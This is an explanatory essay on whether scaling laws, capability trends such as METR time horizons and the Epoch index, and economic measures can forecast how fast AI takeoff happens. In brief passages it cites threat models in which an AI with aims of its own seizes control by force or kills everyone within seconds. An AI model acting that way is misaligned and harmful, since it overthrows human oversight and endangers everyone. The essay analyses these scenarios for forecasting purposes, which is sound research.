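# Can smooth capability curves, biological anchors and scaling laws forecast the speed of AI takeoff?

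## What does "takeoff speed" mean, and how can it be measured?

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) moves from one specified level of capability or impact to a much higher one. The lower level is usually AI that is useful but leaves most intellectual work to people, and the higher level is AI that can do all of that work or has gone far beyond it. In his *Takeoff speeds report* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time to notice danger and respond. He adds that it shortens the period in which researchers can test safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm, and makes it more likely that one company or state gets far ahead before the technology spreads.

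The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its human makers could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, though Yudkowsky notes that many people have since questioned this.

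This argument doesn't imply any particular speed. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, all the generations fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, the first ten take about a thousand years. Each machine designs a better one in both cases, but only the first looks like an explosion.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

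Good also thought his machine would probably be built within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. That timeline, meaning a forecast of when AI reaches some level, proved wrong, but its failure doesn't show how fast progress would be once such a machine existed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also treat the speed of capability gain as a separate point of disagreement in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND.

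Both kinds of forecast depend heavily on the choice of milestones. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound similar, but the median dates are 69 years apart. A figure for takeoff speed therefore means very little unless its author specifies the starting and ending levels.

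Timelines and takeoff speed also affect each other. Davidson argues that, for a given difficulty of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up the research. He defines AGI as AI able to do virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point when he wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected that framing in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange of messages. In his view, the date at which superintelligence comes within reach depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales, so the two sides can't treat it as a fixed point to measure back from.

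### Three rival measures

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence, roughly AI that greatly outperforms people in almost every field. Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, lists Bostrom's classes: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

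Bostrom's scale is easy to understand, but its endpoints are hard to date. A system that beats experts at mathematics but cannot run a shop has no obvious day on which it reaches human level. The scale also starts only at human level, so if AI took over half of all office work in the two years before that, those two years would not count. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the summary of his longer report, therefore looks earlier. He thinks the bigger disagreement is about the period between AI that is below human level but already hugely important and AI that reaches human level.

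In 2018, Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at the recent rate of about 3%, it takes some 24 years. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somewhat weaker AI will come first and already be very valuable.

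Davidson turns the test into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In the historical estimates he uses, the five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios from 2 to a little under 3. Kokotajlo searched the historical record for failures of the slow-takeoff test and found two apparent ones, a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for the older period are sparse, so the count is rough, but a fast takeoff in this sense would be the economy's first in about five thousand years.

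Output can lag far behind capability, or never respond to it, which weakens the test. Production also needs physical inputs such as timber and factories. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of thinking raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Regulation can also keep AI out of whole industries. In the same 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky objects that he expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. On his view there would be no four-year doubling to observe, and if the AI's later production counted as output, the test would indicate a fast takeoff only after everyone was dead. Even if his forecast is wrong, steady economic growth is poor evidence about what the best AI systems can do.

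Davidson's own main measure starts the clock when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and stops it when that share reaches 100%. Each part of that definition matters:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. A plumber's choice of what to do next counts, and turning the wrench does not.
- Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, measured by what people earned while doing it.
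- "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" asks for more than "perform". An AI that can perform half of all tasks, on hardware that can run only one copy, automates almost nothing. There must be enough computing power to replace everyone now doing the work.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thinks a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, could carry AI past 5%, and that by 50% the transformation might already have happened. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so automating 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

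This measure captures capabilities that the output test can miss, because it counts what AI could do if firms chose to use it. But nobody can observe the percentage directly, because there is no agreed list of every task in the economy and the tasks change as new kinds of work appear. An AI may also be able to do a task for some time before it can do it cheaply. Finally, the measure stops at 100%, so it can't track what happens between human-level AI and superintelligence.

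### FLOP, effective compute and straight lines

Most forecasts of takeoff speed are based on the computing power that goes into AI, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP developers use to make a model, excluding those used to run it afterward. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. The A100, an AI chip that Davidson uses as an example, performs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so a thousand of them running for a hundred days perform a little under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

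Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), which are factors of ten. Going from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is 3 OOMs, or a thousandfold increase. A doubling is about 0.3 OOMs.

Raw FLOP leave out half of the story, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with less computation. That is algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines it with the hardware, and Davidson writes it as a product:

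effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In his illustration, one FLOP used with 2025 software may be worth ten used with 2020 software. Suppose that in one year software efficiency doubles, a dollar buys 30% more FLOP and developers double their spending. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 2 × 1.3 × 2, or 5.2. In OOMs, the increases add up to about 0.7 (0.30 + 0.11 + 0.30). The formula assumes that a better method is equivalent to some larger amount of computing with the old methods. It therefore can't represent a new idea that does something the old methods couldn't do with any amount of computing.

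Growth is often plotted on a logarithmic axis because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. If a quantity starts at A and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is A × g<sup>t</sup>, and its logarithm is log A + t × log g, which is a straight line with slope log g. Steady exponential growth therefore looks straight on such a chart, however fast it is. Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, bends upward.

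### A continuous takeoff can still be fast

A curve is continuous if it has no jumps. In the takeoff debate, a discontinuity usually means a jump well above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has risen by 2 points a year and then gains 20 points overnight, it has jumped ten years ahead. Continuity doesn't determine how long a curve takes to climb. A quantity that doubles smoothly every month is continuous, yet it grows tenfold in about three months and ten days. Progress can also be discontinuous but slow, for example if a quantity jumps five years ahead overnight and then hardly changes for decades.

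Some of the argument over continuity therefore has little substance. Yudkowsky points out that one hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, in Chicago, there was a reactor that almost sustained itself. Almost any development has a near miss just before it, if one looks closely enough. The important questions are how useful the near miss is and how long the world has to react to it.

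AI output can follow a smooth curve with a constant growth rate and still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. A reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows this with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1% of human output to 100%, which together with ordinary human growth is enough to double world output, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about a third as much as humans do. Over the preceding four years, world output has risen by only about half, even with human output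 growing 3% a year, so the takeoff counts as fast. According to the reply, real takeoffs will probably be slower than this model implies, partly because humans and AI will produce more together than the sum of what each makes alone.

### One history under three measures

In an imaginary history, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of year 1 and all of them twelve months later. Firms and governments respond much more slowly. Licensing rules keep AI out of medicine and law, unions and courts delay it elsewhere, and factories take years to build, so the benefits reach the economy gradually.

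| Year | Tasks AI could readily automate at year's end | Growth of world output | Output at year's end (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 100% | 10% | 113 |
| 3 to 6 | 100% | 20% a year | 235 |
| 7 | 100% | 50% | 352 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 705 |

Output grows by 20% in each of years 3 to 6, which multiplies it by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07. This four-year doubling is complete before year 8, the first year in which output doubles, so the takeoff is slow on Christiano's test. On Davidson's measure, the takeoff lasts one year. He sets no cut-off between fast and slow, but his examples of the extremes are a month and fifty years, and a year is much closer to a month. If superintelligence arrived eighteen months after AI reached 100%, Bostrom would call the same takeoff moderate.

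Economic growth would still have been an ordinary 3% in the year when AI became able to do everything, so growth figures alone would not have shown the change. Capability can also grow slowly and have a sudden effect. Davidson describes an extreme case in which AI has almost no economic effect because of regulation, until an AGI with aims of its own takes control by force. This could happen even if capability had taken decades to climb from 20% to 100%.

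## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

Effective compute is useful for forecasting only if we can predict performance from it. Scaling laws help with part of this prediction. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data or training compute. Researchers find it by fitting a curve to the results of many training runs.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gives the true next token a probability p, its error at that position is −log p. The model's loss is the average of this error over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the true token a probability of e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%.

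### How researchers fit the law

Large models are too expensive to train more than once, so researchers train many small ones, record the loss of each and extrapolate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this at OpenAI with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They found that loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.050 for compute, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89. The trend held over many orders of magnitude without visibly bending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

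Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times as much training text. Developers largely followed this pattern. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the advice was wrong, using over 400 further training runs at DeepMind. Training normally ends with a gradual reduction in the size of each adjustment to the network. Kaplan's team had timed that reduction identically for every run, so their readings from partway through training underestimated how well short runs could perform. When Hoffmann's team matched the timing to the length of each run, they found that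 model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

Hoffmann's team fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on finite data. Together they make up the reducible error. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

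Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must train on less data. When developers choose the best split, both penalties shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). With the published exponents, that power is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30%, since 10<sup>−0.154</sup> is about 0.70.

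These constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of Hoffmann's charts and fitted the formula again. The published version missed the points badly, and it implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, when Chinchilla itself had used 20. Part of the problem was rounding, since shortening the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to bias the predictions. The fitting software had also stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors later confirmed. The corrected fit is:

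L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

It gives an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla, and somewhat better returns to compute.

| Increase in compute | Reducible error left, published exponents | Reducible error left, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 66% |
| 100 times | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 35% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 12% | 9% |

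The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.92 and raise the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. The two fits differ by 0.12 in their estimates of E, the irreducible loss, and that difference is most of Chinchilla's reducible loss. The fraction of reducible loss that extra compute removes is therefore known more precisely than the total reducible loss.

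Extrapolating a long way adds more uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their data, so projections from the smallest models differed from projections from larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that combines the size and data terms differently from Hoffmann's. On one selection of training runs, its error in far extrapolation was about a sixth of the Hoffmann formula's, but on the full set the two errors were about equal.

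### Error is not capability

Nobody knows what a fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.92 would let a model do. Early evidence suggested that abilities could arrive with little warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

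Performance that stays flat as models grow can still improve with further scaling. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance when trained with 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, without the architectural change they had proposed.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p<sup>5</sup>. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. All-or-nothing marking therefore makes the model appear to learn arithmetic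 suddenly, although its accuracy per digit has improved steadily.

To test this, they kept GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems and changed only how they scored them. When they gave credit for each correct token, scores rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

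This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that partial credit can be a poor measure of arithmetic, since an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), scored models on a continuous measure, the probability they gave to the right option. On two broad exams, performance still rose sharply only once training loss fell below a threshold. Berti and colleagues also describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues trained a model on web text mixed with a small share of factual biographies. When that share was below a critical level, the model memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The transition remained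 when the researchers measured it by loss.

Newer work partly reconciles the two sides. Zhao and colleagues (2026), also covered in the same survey, trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the size where the ability appears, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. A single run can therefore show a real jump even though the probability of success rises smoothly with size. Developers usually train each of their largest models only once, so a new ability could still surprise them.

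Smooth underlying progress is also less reassuring than it seems, because many real jobs count as done only if every step is right. A program that needs a hundred correct steps is little use with ninety-nine. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes such a task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. On Schaeffer's argument, forecasters can track the error per step, which changes smoothly, but an employer would still see a tool go from unreliable to useful after a fairly small improvement.

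Forecasters therefore need a second formula that converts loss into task performance. Du's results suggest that one exists under fixed conditions. Models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well on a task once they reached the same loss. But the relationship can fail when the data changes. Berti's team reports that Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models with the same loss but dramatically different abilities.

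Another approach uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assume that as capability rises, the score on any one benchmark follows an S-curve, staying near zero, then rising, then levelling off near the maximum. This works reasonably well for benchmarks with plenty of data, but it has trouble with the hardest ones, which matter most for a takeoff forecast because they cover what AI can't yet do. When every model scores near zero, the scores contain very little information about how much more capable models must become before scores start to rise.

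### Compute is not calendar time

Hoffmann's formula gives the loss for a certain amount of training compute, but not when anyone will use that much. That depends on chip production, electricity, investment and better algorithms. A tenfold increase in training compute takes about 20 months if compute quadruples every year, and about 40 months if it only doubles.

A timeline from a scaling law therefore always includes a second forecast, usually that recent growth in compute will continue. That assumption largely determines the predicted takeoff speed. Steady exponential growth in compute shrinks the reducible error by a constant percentage each year. With superexponential growth, that percentage would rise over time, although every point would still lie on Hoffmann's curve.

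### Each law belongs to one recipe

Chinchilla used roughly the same compute as Gopher and got a better result, so a scaling law can't be a fixed relationship between compute and performance. By the corrected formula, the better split between model size and data improved the result about as much as doubling the compute would have. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future methods should also aim to raise the exponents on size and data. If both reached one half, the value that simple theory suggests, ten times the compute would remove about 44% of the reducible error instead of 30%.

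Effective compute can account for many improvements of this kind, but some methods don't behave like a constant multiplier on FLOP. Wei and colleagues report that training models to follow written instructions hurt the performance of models trained with 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP or less, and helped only at around 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, also began to beat ordinary prompting at about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Researchers who tried either method only on small models would have dismissed that method.

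Developers have also stopped allocating compute as the law assumes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss with a fixed training budget. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. That is an inefficient way to minimise loss, but a small model is much cheaper to run, and the savings add up when millions of people use it.

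The bigger change is that a growing share of progress comes from compute spent after this first stage of training, on reinforcement learning and inference, which Hoffmann's law doesn't cover. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. Inference compute is what the model uses while answering, for instance to reason at length or try several solutions.

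When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published charts of accuracy on a mathematics competition against the compute used in training and the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of each, so each equal gain required multiplying compute by about the same factor. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that the gains from this approach saturate after two to four extra reasoning steps, which is hard to reconcile with those charts. But the charts covered only one kind of problem. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so the trend must eventually flatten, unlike a power law for loss, which can be extended indefinitely.

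The returns to inference compute vary so much between tasks because some answers are easier to check than others. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. A hundred attempts then include at least one success 63% of the time, and a thousand almost always do. This is a large gain if a computer can check the answers, as it can for a formal proof or a program with good tests. Without a way to recognise the right answer, the extra attempts may help very little. Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable score to learn from. Fast progress in mathematics and programming is therefore weak evidence of equally fast progress in fields like business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.

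### Research effort is outside the formula

Hoffmann's formula has no term for researchers, though they design the chips that make compute cheaper and find the methods that change the formula's constants. A scaling law takes the results of their work as given. That's sensible for most purposes, because a developer planning next year's training run can treat the available methods as roughly fixed.

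A scaling law covers only one part of the feedback loop that Good described, the step from effective compute to lower loss. Leaving out the rest is a serious flaw in a forecast of takeoff speed. The runs behind Kaplan's and Hoffmann's fits were done when people did the research, so the data can't show how quickly the inputs would grow if AI took over the work.

### Do diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion?

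Some sceptics think the scaling laws are evidence against an explosion. El Louadi argues that they show smooth, predictable improvement across more than six orders of magnitude, with no inflection point where AI begins to accelerate its own development. He adds that progress is getting more expensive. By his figures, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He concludes that the gains come from resources that humans control and that AI isn't generating them itself.

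The main chart behind this argument can't support it. El Louadi explains that he calculated its line of "observed" loss by applying Kaplan's law to the historical growth of training compute, rather than by measuring losses. The line therefore leaves out any improvement in algorithms, including any that AI had produced. The MMLU figures have a different problem, which is that yearly gains must shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%, whatever is happening to their abilities elsewhere.

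Diminishing returns to compute are compatible with an explosion if compute grows fast enough. With Hoffmann's published exponents, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute, or nearly two orders of magnitude. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year at first, and each halving of the error makes AI good enough at research to double this growth rate. The first halving then takes about two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series fits into four years. If AI doesn't help with research, every halving takes about two years. The scaling law is the same in both cases, so it can't rule out the start of an explosion, though physical limits would interrupt one long before the series finished.

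Loss is also an awkward measure for this argument, because the level it can't fall below, E (the unpredictability of text), doesn't limit scientific ability. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, and no theorem limits its research skill to what helps it predict text.

Part of the sceptical case still holds. With chips and methods fixed, an AI can't improve itself much by scaling, because it can't obtain the 90 times as much compute needed to halve its error. In a software-driven explosion, new methods would have to supply all of that increase. Software efficiency would have to double six or seven times for every halving of the error, or between five and six times with the corrected exponents. Whether AI researchers could keep finding such improvements depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which scaling laws don't measure.

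The smoothness is also evidence against one route to a fast takeoff, in which somebody trains a slightly larger model with existing methods and its loss suddenly collapses. Hundreds of training runs, from tiny networks to models with billions of parameters, have shown no such collapse. If loss does start to fall much faster, the cause is more likely to be a new method or much faster growth in effective compute.

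## How well do trends in measured capability extrapolate?

To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster has to predict how fast compute will grow and then convert loss into useful ability. Many forecasters skip both steps and instead plot the measured capabilities of the best AI systems against calendar time, then extend the line. This trend includes the effects of more compute, better algorithms and new training methods. But it doesn't explain why progress happens, so forecasters can't use it to tell when progress will speed up or stop.

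Two capability curves are behind most of these forecasts: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How METR measures time horizons

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research nonprofit METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon is different from how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people.

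The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one automatically. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β × log<sub>2</sub>(h/t)

Here p is the AI's probability of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the AI's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, both sides are zero and p is 50%. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.7, the AI succeeds on about 80% of four-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

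Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

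The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people attempted a typical task, and that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. It also finds that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

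The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense, because an error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor raises the line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one error that would change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional.

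In March 2026, METR also fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction delays a forecast by about six weeks.

### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed for putting many benchmarks on one scale. The S-curve they assume for each benchmark is:

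score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how steeply scores rise, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Only the difference between C and D matters, so the scale's zero is arbitrary. Ho's team set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

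The best available capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The points lie close to a straight line, although release dates play no part in estimating C. But a unit of C has no everyday meaning, so Ho and colleagues matched their scores to METR's horizons and found this relationship:

time horizon = e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>

An extra 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so it doubles roughly every four months. The same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Because a curve's shape depends partly on the units chosen, neither chart alone can establish that AI is improving exponentially in a sense that doesn't depend on those units.

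Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the index, with larger numbers. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The best score then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. On this index, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

That pace roughly agrees with METR's recent figures. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then give three doublings, again one every four months. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because forecasters derived the conversion from METR's own horizons.

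### The forecast depends on the starting year

In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a version of its task suite with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. METR then estimated the doubling time over three periods, and the estimates differed by more than a factor of two. AI would need 3.8 doublings to get from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours.

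| Data used | Doubling time | Time from 12 hours to one working month | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.0 years | early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 years | mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.9 years | early 2027 |

Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon affects the wait about as much as the choice of period does. At 131 days per doubling, the wait is 1.8 years if the true horizon was 5.3 hours and six months if it was 66 hours.

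A longer period provides more data but gives weight to models built by very different methods, such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, five years before the first reasoning models. A shorter period is more relevant if something changed in 2024, but it relies on fewer models and on the noisiest measurements. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in the months before April 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

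METR's original method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, so a trend that starts with it in 2023 includes this easier range, which is another reason to be cautious about extrapolating it.

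But the faster pace continued after the easy stretch ended. From o1 in December 2024 to Opus 4.6 fourteen months later, the horizon grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 102 days. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time was about 143 days, well below the long-run 196. The speed-up since 2024 is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

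The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers cannot keep increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning as rapidly as they have been. When that training takes 1% of the compute budget, a developer can multiply it by ten without buying more chips. Once it takes half of the budget, it can only grow about as fast as the budget does.

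The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential data on unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, capability has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out.

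This acceleration doesn't appear in Epoch's public index, perhaps because, as Naam argues, much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also relays METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. We also can't tell from the curve how much of the change was caused by AI's own research work.

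### Exponential, superexponential or S-shaped?

A forecaster also has to choose what kind of curve to extend. METR found that an exponential fitted data from models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But this comparison doesn't rule out milder superexponential growth, which would still far outpace an exponential in the long run.

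If each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, and the first took 131 days, the second would take 118 days and the third 106. Infinitely many doublings would take 131/(1 − 0.9), or 1,310 days, so the horizon would become infinite in about 3.6 years if no physical limit intervened.

| Horizon reached, starting from 12 hours | Doublings | Constant 131-day doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
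|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| About 6 working years | 10 | 3.6 years | 2.3 years |
| About 6,300 working years | 20 | 7.2 years | 3.2 years |

The two curves reach the one-month horizon about two months apart. METR's measurements are far too noisy to detect that difference, but it grows to four years after twenty doublings. A capability curve can therefore work well for near-term forecasts and still provide very little information about takeoff speed, which depends on the part where the two curves diverge.

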